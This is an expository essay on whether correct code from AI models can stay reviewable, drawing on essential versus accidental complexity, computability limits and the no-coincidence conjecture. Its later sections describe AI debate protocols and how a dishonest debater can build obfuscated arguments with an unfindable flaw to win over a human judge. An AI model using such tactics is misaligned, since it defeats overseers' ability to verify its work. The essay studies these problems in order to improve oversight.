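# Can correct code from strong AI models stay reviewable? Essential and accidental complexity

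## What essential and accidental complexity mean for code review

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into use, looking for errors that the tests missed and for choices that will cause trouble later. For most of the history of software, a person wrote the code, and the reviewer could ask that person what a line was for. AI models now write code too, and some work as coding agents that edit files, run the program, read the errors and try again with little supervision. Code from AI models can pass its tests and still be hard for a person to check. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that the hard part of engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it.

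How much anyone can ease that decision depends on why the code is difficult to review. Some of the difficulty may come from the way the model wrote the code, and a better-written version would behave the same but take less time to check. The rest may come from the problem itself, so any correct solution will have it. Since 1986, software engineers have called the first kind accidental complexity and the second essential complexity.

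### Essence and accident

The computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, took the terms "essential" and "accidental" from Aristotle. The essence of software is the set of interlocking concepts behind it: data, relationships among data, algorithms, and function calls. These concepts can be represented in many different ways and remain the same. Accidental difficulties come with making software today but aren't inherent in it, such as an awkward programming language or a long wait for the machine. "Accidental" here means roughly "incidental", not "caused by mishap".

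Brooks gave the essence of software four properties, and each affects code review. The first is complexity. Programmers merge similar parts into one, so a larger program has more *different* parts. These parts also interact, and complexity grows faster than size, so a reviewer cannot read a tenth of a program and infer the rest. The second is conformity, which means that much of a program has to fit other people's institutions and systems. Their rules follow no principle, and redesigning the software alone cannot remove the complexity they add. An odd-looking line may therefore be right because of a rule that appears nowhere in the code. The third is changeability. Successful software keeps changing, along with its users and machines, so nobody can review it once and for all. The fourth is invisibility, which means that software has no natural picture. Its control flow, data flow and dependencies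 form separate graphs laid over one another, so a reviewer has nothing like a building's floor plan to work from.

The best-known argument in the essay is arithmetic. If a share *a* of the effort is accidental, removing all of it leaves 1 − *a*, and the work goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. The gain is tenfold when *a* is nine tenths, but only twofold when *a* is one half. Brooks thought that the large accidental difficulties were already gone (most observers, he wrote, credited high-level languages alone with at least a fivefold gain) and that conceptual work now took most of the time. He therefore argued that there was no silver bullet, meaning no single advance that would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

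The same arithmetic applies to code review. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer spends 40 minutes on a change. She spends 25 of them decoding misleading names, reading a function that nothing uses and working out that two blocks do the same thing. In the other 15, she works out what the change has to do and checks whether it does it. A rewrite that removed all the clutter would save the 25 minutes and make the review about 2.7 times as fast, but better style couldn't reduce the remaining 15. Removing half of the clutter would bring the review down to 27.5 minutes. A rewrite could make the review ten times as fast only if accidental complexity took up at least 36 of the 40 minutes. This calculation leaves out missed errors, which clutter may also cause.

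### A test for powers of two

The three Python functions below check whether a whole number is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). All three return the same answer for every whole number.

```python
def check(n):
    flag = False
    temp = n
    count = 0
    if temp > 0:
        while True:
            if temp == 1:
                flag = True
                break
            else:
                if temp % 2 != 0:
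                    flag = False
                    break
                else:
                    temp = temp // 2
                    count = count + 1
    else:
        flag = False
    if flag == True:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

```python
def is_power_of_two(n):
    if n < 1:
        return False
    while n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    return n == 1
```

```python
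def is_power_of_two(n):
    return n > 0 and (n & (n - 1)) == 0
```

The cluttered loop and the clean loop both halve the number while it is even, then check whether 1 remains. In the cluttered loop, `count` has no effect on the answer, two lines set `flag` to a value it already has, and the last four lines convert a truth value to the same truth value. All of this is accidental complexity, which is difficulty that comes from how a solution is written or built and could be removed without changing what it does. Essential complexity comes from the problem and remains in every correct solution. This problem has very little of it. Whatever the method or style, a reviewer has to know that 1 counts as a power of two and that zero and the negative numbers do not.

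The one-line test for a power of two has almost no clutter to remove, yet a reviewer who has never seen the trick cannot tell whether it is right. In binary, a power of two is a single 1 followed by zeros, so 8 is 1000. Subtracting one turns the lowest 1 into a 0 and every zero below it into a 1, so 7 is 0111. The AND operation (`&`) keeps a 1 only where both numbers have one, so `n & (n - 1)` is *n* with its lowest 1 cleared. For 8 the result is zero, so 8 passes the test. For 12, or 1100, the result is 1000, so 12 fails. The condition `n > 0` is needed because zero has no 1s and would otherwise pass. A reviewer who recognises the trick but doesn't know why it works may not see what would go wrong without that condition.

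This is an unstated justification, meaning a reason the code works that neither the code nor its comments give. A comment such as "clears the lowest 1; a power of two has only one" would supply the reason without changing how the function runs, so the *absence* of the reason is accidental. The problem itself doesn't require anyone to know the fact about binary numbers, because the bit trick depends on it but the loops do not. For a harder problem, every correct solution might depend on some such fact, and a reviewer would then have to learn it however the code was written.

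Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it for the knowledge that lets a person do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain why each part is what it is, including reasons that the text leaves out. Naur described a group that took over a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, in order to extend it. The group had the annotated text, long written discussions of the design and the original team's advice. Even so, several of their main proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and amounted to patches that would have destroyed the compiler's structure. The original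 team saw these problems immediately. About ten years later, after other programmers had continued the work without the original team, the structure was still visible but no longer of any use.

Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild the theory of a program from its documentation alone. Taken literally, this would make the comment on the bit trick useless, though it is clearly useful. His cases, drawn from his own experience or from what colleagues told him, concern large systems and the design of changes to them. A reviewer needs much less understanding to judge whether one small function does its job. But reviewers also have to judge whether a change suits the system around it, and there Naur's account is harder to dismiss. He observed that programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways that all behave correctly, and that only someone with the theory can tell which of them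 fit the program and which are patches stuck on to it.

### Where the line falls

Brooks counted algorithms as part of the essence, so by his definition the choice between the loop and the bit trick is essential. Moseley and Marks (2006), in *Out of the Tar Pit*, define essential complexity as what is inherent in the problem as the users see it and everything else as accidental, which makes both the loop and the bit trick accidental. If a team could by any possible means satisfy the users without dealing with some complication, that complication is not essential. A loop counter, for example, cannot be essential to the problem of users who do not know what one is. Complexity that programmers add for speed is also accidental. One of the paper's examples is a procedure that stores the results of a slow calculation to avoid repeating it. Without the store, the procedure shrinks to one line and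 returns the same answers.

Moseley and Marks accept that any real project will have some accidental complexity, but they reject the premise that most of the complexity in present systems is essential. They mainly blame mutable state, meaning values that a program can change as it runs. Each added bit of state doubles the number of conditions the program may be in, and testing it in one condition doesn't show how it behaves in the others. They also question whether difficulty must grow faster than size. They follow Edsger Dijkstra, who assumed that with good abstractions the effort of understanding a program need grow only in proportion to its length, though he claimed only that experience had not yet disproved this. This matters a great deal for review because, if Brooks is right, a program twice as long takes more than twice as long to check.

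In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, Dan Luu disputes the numbers used in the arithmetic. He writes that accidental complexity has completely dominated every non-trivial problem he has worked on. In one example, modern tools let him search a large volume of logs at least ten times faster than he could have in 1986. Nearly all of the remaining work was still accidental, because with a more uniform log format he would not have needed to write any code to read the logs. Another example was a set of queries on computer usage, which nobody in 1986 would have considered attempting. He could not believe that more than 1% of that work was essential. Luu infers that examining current work cannot establish an upper limit on the gains from better tools, because the worst accidental complexity is in tasks that people do not yet try.

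Luu also denies that there is a sharp line between essential and accidental complexity. Brooks accepted that buying a component addresses essential complexity, whereas a better language removes only accidental complexity. But a text-matching library saves the programmer the same work whether it comes from a vendor or is bundled with the language. Luu cites the programmer Michael Feathers's remark that one person's essential complexity is another person's accidental complexity.

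Long before Luu wrote, Brooks (1995) answered earlier critics in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*. He called the size of the accidental share a question of fact that measurement could in principle settle. He put it at about half or less, which he said was only his opinion, and noted that nobody had claimed nine tenths. (Luu claims far more than that for his own work.) The computer scientist David Harel had objected in 1992 to the sharp separation of essence from accident, and Brooks replied that the separation was the whole point of the 1986 paper. Yet he also allowed that not all complexity is inevitable, and that much of it comes from the implementation's data structures, algorithms and connections rather than from the outside world. That brings him closer to Moseley and Marks than the 1986 slogan would suggest.

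Brooks and Luu estimated the accidental share of the effort of building software, but neither measured it. A reviewer doesn't have to fetch logs or struggle with a plotting library, but does have to read other people's clutter. The formula still applies to review, but Brooks's estimate of half and Luu's of 99% do not.

A reviewer can treat a difficulty as accidental if a different version of the program with the same outputs would avoid it. The reviewer considers running time separately. The stored results and the bit trick are therefore both accidental, although removing either makes the program slower. If the specification, the statement of what the program must do, sets a time limit, then a program that misses the limit is incorrect, and any complication shared by all the solutions that meet it becomes essential.

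### What practitioners make of it in 2026

People who write about coding agents often use the distinction, but more often to discuss writing code than reading it. Burk, in *Coding Agents Are the Cure against Accidental Complexity*, calls agents the closest thing to a silver bullet for accidental complexity since high-level languages replaced assembly, but grants that they make no architectural decision easier. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026), a thematic analysis, assigns boilerplate, translation, scaffolding, documentation and some debugging to the machine, and lists understanding what users need, negotiating trade-offs and designing abstractions as work that stays hard. A developer's essay, *Let's talk about LLMs*, applies the nine-tenths argument to language models.

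*The Specification Paradox* (2026) warns that the effort of understanding, validating and maintaining generated code may offset part of the apparent gain from generating it. Wes McKinney, a programmer who says he now writes almost no code by hand, reports that agents also add complexity. In his experience, they are so good at removing accidental complexity that they generate more of it, in the form of defensive boilerplate and overwrought solutions, and they cannot reliably tell it from essential complexity. In two of his projects, agents began to struggle at around 100,000 lines with the volume of code left by earlier agent sessions. This is one expert's account of his own work, and he adds that the problems may look quaint in two years.

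The proposed remedies are designed for reviewers who will not read everything. The Next Web's *Complexity is the ceiling*, by an engineer at a legal-research company, recommends modules with a simple interface that hides a large implementation. The reviewer checks the contract, the tests and any risky internals, and skips the rest. Software Wrighter Lab (2026), a personal blog, describes a tool that holds agents to fixed limits on file and module size. The blog treats these limits as accidental complexity taken on deliberately, because without them an agent will produce a 600-line file that is technically correct but still a mess.

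*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) starts from a rule that the designer Larry Tesler formulated around 1984, that every application has an irreducible amount of complexity, which design can move but not remove. In the experiment, coding agents worked through the same fixed list of change requests under five conditions. Four separate measures of total complexity stayed steady across all five, while the placement of the complexity shifted. In one design, for instance, an AI reviewer gathered the code and the changes into fewer places but left the number of files and the coupling between parts as they were. Tesler's rule predicts steady totals, but the totals would also stay steady if the agents added about the same amount of unnecessary complexity every time. The only way to distinguish these explanations is to find a simpler version that still does the job.

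### Readable, reviewable, checkable

Readable code is easy to follow as text. Researchers usually measure this through proxies such as naming, length and branching, and the bit trick scores better than both loops on length and branching. Code is reviewable if a competent person can tell, in the time allowed, whether it is correct. (Research papers call such code "legible".) A reviewer with two minutes and no knowledge of binary arithmetic could not verify the uncommented bit trick, but may well be able to verify the cluttered loop, since anyone patient can trace it by hand. Code can be correct only relative to a specification. Brooks thought that arriving at a complete and consistent specification was the hardest part of the software task, and a reviewer who lacks one can judge only whether the code looks plausible.

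Whether code is checkable depends on who checks it. A prover, the model that produces a solution, hands it to a verifier, which is a weaker model or a person. The solutions are checkable if that verifier accepts the correct ones (completeness) and rejects the incorrect ones (soundness). A reviewer who rejects every function containing a bit operation is sound on those functions but not complete, because the correct ones are rejected too. One who approves anything with a confident comment will let incorrect code through, and so is not sound. Deleting `n > 0` from the bit trick makes the function wrong for zero, and keeping the comment makes that error easier to miss. Reviewable code is code that a human verifier can check in limited time. Code can also be checkable but unreadable, if it comes with a proof that a small trusted program verifies.

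Requiring code to be reviewable can reduce accuracy, slow the code down or take more effort. Accuracy falls if a model solves fewer problems when it has to write for a weaker verifier. When training causes this loss, researchers call it a legibility tax. The code runs slower when the clear method is the slow one. For an unsigned 64-bit number, the clean loop may need 63 halvings, while the bit trick needs only a few operations. The effort includes the computation a model uses to rewrite, explain or prove its code, and the hours people spend on specifications and on reading explanations. It is often possible to trade one of these drawbacks for another. For example, adding a comment to the bit trick keeps its speed but gives people one more line to write and read.

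### Two rival claims

People who agree that AI-written code is opaque can disagree about why. One view is that the opacity is removable, because models write obscure code only when their training and their users reward passing tests, and a clear version with the same behaviour would take modest effort to write. Another view is that correct solutions to hard problems are opaque by nature. On this view, the reviewer struggles because the problem is beyond her, and she would struggle as much with a version written by the best human programmer.

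For easy problems, the two views predict much the same thing, because the essential part is small either way. Their predictions differ more as problems get harder. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewing a difficult change takes 200 minutes. If the opacity is removable, perhaps 180 of those minutes are accidental, and a good rewrite cuts the review to 20. If it is inherent, the same rewrite saves only 20 minutes. The original review time is the same in both cases, so measuring it alone can't show which view is right. A more useful test would keep the code's behaviour fixed, change how it is written or explained, and measure how much time and how many errors the change saves at each level of difficulty. The views also differ on how much accuracy and speed are lost, and how much extra effort is needed, to make code reviewable. If opacity is removable, these losses and the extra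 effort should stay roughly level as problems get harder. If it is inherent, they should grow until no correct solution is left that a person could judge in the time available.

A model might be able to give a full and true reason for its code, but that reason might run to 300 pages. The code would then be explained but still not reviewable. For the optimistic view to hold, someone must be able to write down a reason that is short enough to read.

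One clear rewrite is enough to show that a program's opacity was accidental, but a failed rewrite shows only that nobody has found a clear version yet. Luu saw the same problem with any limit inferred from the tools available at the time. Showing that the opacity is essential, meaning that no clear version exists, requires an argument about every program that could solve the problem, including those nobody has written.

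## What theory says about whether every correct program can be made checkable

### Many programs, one specification

If a task has one correct program, it has infinitely many. A programmer can rename a variable, reorder two independent steps or swap one algorithm for another, and the program will still meet the specification. With so many correct programs, it would be surprising if all of them were hard to understand.

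Machine learning has a formal version of this argument. There, a model is a rule that predicts an answer from data, and its error measures how far its predictions miss. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) asked when a simple model can do as well as a complicated one. The Rashomon set is all the models under consideration whose error is within a small margin of the best, and the Rashomon ratio is the share of models that belong to this set.

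A simple and accurate model is likely to exist when the ratio of good models to all models is large. Suppose there are 100,000 models, 1% of them are good, and the simple ones are 526 chosen at random. The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or 0.5%. If at least one is good, the best simple model's error on the training data exceeds the lowest true error of any model by at most the margin, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. Semenova and colleagues calculate that this guarantee holds with at least 99% probability. It takes 104 simple models to get the same guarantee if 5% of all models are good, and 5,156 if 0.1% are.

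Semenova and colleagues call it artificial to assume that simple models are a random sample of complicated ones, since real simple models aren't. They also give two more natural conditions. If the error changes smoothly as the model changes, and every complicated model has a simple one close to it, then a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Nobody can measure the true Rashomon set, because that would require knowing the error on all possible data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from the same work that if several very different learning methods do about equally well on the data, the set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model.

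For programs that must meet an exact specification, this is only an analogy. Changing `n > 0` to `n >= 0` in the bit trick for powers of two adds one character, and the function now accepts zero. So error does not change smoothly with the text, and a program close to a correct one is usually wrong. An exact specification also leaves no margin for a slightly worse program to count as correct. Finally, we can conclude little from a large number of correct programs when many of them are the same program with an unused counter added.

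If many programs do the same task, then a short program does it too, at least when the task is to print one fixed text without taking any input. Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that if random bits, read as a program, print the text with probability 2^−s, then some program of about s bits also prints it. The short program in his proof runs all possible programs side by side, adds up the probabilities of the programs that print each text, and uses a stored number to pick out the right text. It could run for longer than the age of the universe, and reading it would tell a reviewer nothing about the text.

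### Why nobody can certify the minimum

Any correct program puts an upper limit on its problem's essential complexity, but a lower limit has to hold for every possible correct program. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that there are limits to what can be proved about this even for length, the easiest kind of complexity to define exactly. His result applies to formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules whose theorems a program can list. A formal system that proves only true statements can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest for their output. Infinitely many shortest programs exist, because there are infinitely many possible outputs and each has one.

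The proof uses a program P that lists the formal system's theorems until it finds one of the form "Q is the shortest program for its output", where Q is longer than P. P then runs Q and prints its output. If P found such a theorem, P would be a shorter program with the same output as Q, so the theorem would be false. A system that proves only true statements therefore has no such theorem. Every program it proves shortest is at most as long as P, and only finitely many programs are that short.

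Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out proving that some very small program is the shortest, because P has to contain the whole formal system. The theorem also assumes that programs may run for any length of time. If a specification fixes the largest input and a time limit, someone could in principle run every shorter program on every input and see which ones work. That search is finite but impractically large, since there are 2^800 possible texts of just 100 eight-bit characters. Some particular problems have lower limits too. For example, any method that sorts *n* items by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case. But that limit applies only to one family of methods, and it concerns the number of steps a program takes rather than how hard the program is to read.

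Length also doesn't measure how hard code is to read, as the bit trick shows. Review time has no formal definition, so no theorem covers it directly, and there is no reason to expect minimum review time to be easier to certify than minimum length. In practice, then, a claim that some code is as clear as it could be is based on failed attempts to make it clearer.

### Choosing a program that has a proof

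Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a given property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. This applies to meeting a specification of what a program should compute, whenever some programs meet the specification and others don't.

The power-of-two function shows why. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for any program, whether it gives the right answer for every whole number. From any program M, we can build a new one that first runs M, ignores the result, and then applies the bit trick to its own input. The new program is correct if M eventually stops, but it never gives an answer if M runs forever. The algorithm would therefore reveal whether M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.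 The general proof uses the same construction when a program that never stops lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

Software can still be verified despite Rice's theorem, which rules out a single algorithm that works on every program, including those built to defeat it. An author who wants a program checked can choose which correct program to submit and can attach a proof. The theorem doesn't apply to naming, length or branching, because these are properties of a program's text, not its behavior.

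An author working within one fixed formal system cannot always find a correct program that the system can prove correct. For example, a specification might require a program to print 1 if F, a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, is consistent (free of contradictions), and 0 if it is not. If F is consistent, the program `print(1)` is correct. But proving in F that it meets the specification would amount to proving F's consistency in F, which Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows is impossible for a consistent system of this kind. The same is true of every other correct program, whatever its length, because F can confirm that the program prints 1 by following the run step by step, but cannot prove that 1 is the right output. A stronger system can supply the proof, and the program has no practical use.

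Another idea is to write in a language whose programs always halt, so that reviewers don't have to check for programs that run forever. One example is a language in which every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts. Manuel Blum showed in *On the Size of Machines* (1967) that using such a language can make programs longer by more than any computable limit. For any computable function f, such as f(s) = 2^s, some task has a program of length s in an ordinary language, but its shortest program in the always-halting language is longer than f(s).

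Blum's proof is much like Chaitin's. In the always-halting language, one can confirm that a program is the shortest for its task by finding, for each shorter program, an input on which the two give different answers. Every run halts, so the search succeeds if the program really is the shortest. An ordinary program P can therefore list these shortest programs until it reaches one, Q, that is longer than f(length of P), and then behave like Q. P and Q do the same task, and no program shorter than Q does it in the always-halting language. If f(s) = 2^s and P has 1,000 bits, Q has more than 2^1000 bits.

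The task in the proof is artificial, and the theorem gives no reason to expect payroll software to grow at all in such a language. P is also hard to understand, since a reader has to find Q to know what P does. But the theorem does rule out a general guarantee that moving to a safer language will lengthen a program by at most some fixed factor.

### Short programs that resist checking

This function is easy to read, and nobody knows whether it always finishes.

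```python
def reaches_one(n):
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
    return True
```

Starting from 6, the loop passes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture says that the loop reaches 1 from every positive whole number. Computers have confirmed this for every starting number up to 2^68 and beyond, but no one has a proof, so a reviewer can understand each line in seconds and still be unable to approve the function.

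Whether this difficulty is essential depends on the specification. If the function only has to return `True` for every positive whole number, `return True` is enough, and the difficulty was accidental. If the function must instead return the number of steps the sequence takes to reach 1 from every positive whole number, the difficulty is essential. A proof that a program meets this specification, however it is written, would also prove the Collatz conjecture, so no rewrite can remove the difficulty.

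The same difficulty arises in the busy beaver problem, which is to find how long a Turing machine of a given size can run before it halts. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a small table of rules. With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries and fits on one line. S(5) is the largest number of steps that any such machine takes on a blank tape before it halts. Proving its value requires finding the halting machine that runs longest and showing that every machine still running after that many steps will never halt.

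Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) is 47,176,870, a result their online collaboration had announced in 2024. It was the first new busy beaver value determined in more than 40 years. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and all of it was verified by Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. General methods worked for nearly all the machines, but a handful needed their own proofs, even though their tables were no longer than the others.

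A program of ten rules can be extremely hard to check, then become checkable once somebody finds a proof. The proof here is vastly longer than the programs, and hardly anyone will read it in full. Tibor Radó, who introduced the function S in 1962, showed that no algorithm computes it for every number of states, so no single method can keep extending these results indefinitely. Among six-state machines, the collaboration has already found one, nicknamed Antihydra, whose halting depends on an unsolved problem much like the Collatz conjecture.

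### Does every surprising fact have a reason?

The results of Chaitin, Rice and Blum don't rule out a more modest hope, that a program that does something remarkable always has some feature that accounts for it, even if no full proof exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a similar principle for mathematics in general: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of pi instead of 10%, he would expect there to be an explanation.

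In 2025 Eric Neyman turned this into an exact conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, which looks for explanations of how neural networks behave. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, networks of simple logic gates in which no step loses information, so each output comes from exactly one input. A reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits has property P if no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

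A random circuit is very unlikely to have property P. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has a chance of about 2^−n of producing an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The chance that none of them does is about e^(−2^n). When *n* is 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs, each with a chance of 1 in 1,024, and the probability of no match is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits do have P for simple reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns *n* final zeros into *n* final ones.

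The conjecture is that a single efficient verifier can recognise such reasons. The verifier receives a circuit and some advice, and its running time grows only as a power of their combined size. For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes the verifier accept, but for 99% of random circuits no advice does. "Reasonably short" again means bounded by a power of the circuit's size, though the Alignment Research Center suspects that advice roughly as long as the circuit would be enough.

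The 99% threshold makes the conjecture plausible. If the verifier had to reject *every* circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. If NP = coNP, every logical formula with no solution would have a short proof that it has none. Formulas are linked to property P because any circuit with one output bit can be turned into a reversible circuit that leaves its last *n* bits alone when the original outputs 1 and flips them all when it outputs 0. The new circuit has property P exactly when the original never outputs 1.

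Under the weaker demand, the verifier will accept some circuits that lack P. By the same kind of estimate, a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits untouched and scrambles the rest has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits like this do have P, perhaps for no deeper reason, and the verifier has to accept those. It will then also accept others that look the same but lack P. In code review, this would be like approving a change because its structure makes correctness unsurprising, without knowing that it is correct.

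No one has proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, it can probably be neither proved nor refuted from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by pure chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger ones. The weakened version applies its 99% test only to random circuits that lack P. Hilton, who works on the conjecture, is happy with either version. He has said that the center would have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out not to be an outrageous coincidence among random circuits. In 2025 the center reorganised its work around a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a neural network's outputs better than random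 sampling can.

A correct program is also a kind of coincidence, since almost no text typed at random would meet the program's specification. If the principle extended to programs, correct code would come with a reason that a machine could check, but people might not be able to understand it. The center says it isn't looking for explanations that humans can understand, because it doesn't think it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. The optimistic view of code review requires a reason short enough to read, and the conjecture would not guarantee one even if it were true.

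### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A reviewer may not need to read the whole argument for why a program is correct. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges only the narrow point on which they end up disagreeing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large code change. The attacking model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defending model traces the function and cites a library's documentation. The attacker replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the change.

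The judge in a debate can have very little to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) treats the disputed computation as a circuit, and the first debater gives the value of every gate. The second debater names one faulty gate, and the judge checks its value against its two inputs. Identifying one gate in a million takes 20 bits, so the judge reads only those bits and the values of the gate and its two inputs. This depends on the second debater being able to find the faulty gate.

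In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied.

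They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Efficient tests show that the number has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no factor is below some number X and that none is above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones.

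Their recipe for a bad argument is easy to follow. A debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and so on. The honest side can't avoid the difficulty by offering a simple argument, because honest arguments also have many steps that must all hold. They laid out two honest arguments as trees, and less than half of each tree already contained around 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

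If an argument for a piece of code has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive unless it has many flaws. They had no fix for this problem. They also observed that experts can justifiably feel 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can write down an argument that a layperson could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a computation may be short in a form that an AI model can judge but infeasibly long in a form that a person can judge.

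### Debate with probabilities

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the prover, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims. The second debater, an estimator called Bob, only gives the probability that each one is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. She earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has the direction right.

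Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten and doesn't know which it is. Bob can predict that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. His estimates fit his view that the main claim is false, and Alice can't point to one that is far off. If she picks a sub-claim and hides a flaw among ten parts of it in the next round, Bob's estimates will be off by about 1%, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find.

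A dishonest Alice loses on average, over many questions, to a Bob who uses more computation than she does. How much more he needs depends heavily on the number of sub-claims per round, *q*, because his effort includes a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of *q* steps to hold, a single error overturns it, so ρ is *q*.

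Arguments that a program is correct are usually unstable, because one bad boundary case makes the program wrong, however many other cases it handles. The protocol rejects an honest Alice who has only unstable arguments. For code review, this makes it sound on average but incomplete, since it will reject some correct programs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the author of a code change could supply so many tests that no single one matters much. That would make the argument stable, but it would show only that the code probably behaves as intended, which is a weaker claim than correctness on every input. They also suggest using a proof checker for mathematical sub-claims and keeping debate for the fuzzier ones.

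The theory is still changing. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by how that preprint defined stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since replaced the average-case guarantee with one that holds for each individual question. In its protocol, Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues there for *d* rounds. If Alice's original claim is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

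How much this saves depends almost entirely on how each step of the argument depends on its sub-claims. Take three rounds with 99 sub-claims in each, which gives 970,299 end points. If every step needs a two-thirds majority of its sub-claims to hold, ρ is about 4, and a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 64. If every step needs all 99 to hold, ρ is 99, and the guarantee is no better than checking one end point picked at random. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions. Programs tend to need arguments in which every sub-claim must hold, and for those, this kind of debate gains nothing over checking everything.

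The black-box condition fits human judgement, since nobody can inspect a person's reasoning the way they can inspect a program's code. With a formal specification, the judge can be a program whose code is open to inspection, and the lower bound no longer applies. Certificates and machine-checked proofs take advantage of this. Neither paper tests its protocol on real models, so it is also unknown how often the arguments models give for their code would be stable.

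### A case where the price is known

For some problems, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much worse a readable answer can be than the best one. One such problem is clustering, which means sorting data points into groups of similar ones. In the version called k-medians, a program picks *k* centres and assigns each point to the nearest one, aiming to minimise the sum of the distances from the points to their centres. The boundaries of the best grouping may depend on many features at once, for example through a weighted sum of age, weight and height.

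In this line of research, a grouping is readable if a threshold tree describes it. Each question in the tree is whether a single feature is above some value, such as whether age is above 40, and each of the tree's *k* end points is one group. A person can place any new point by answering at most *k* − 1 questions. The price of explainability is the cost of the best threshold tree divided by the cost of the best unrestricted grouping, on the data that makes this ratio largest.

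Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that the k-medians cost of the best threshold tree is at most 1 + H(k−1) times the optimum, where k is the number of groups and H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This limit is about 3.83 times the optimum for ten groups and about 6.18 times for 100.

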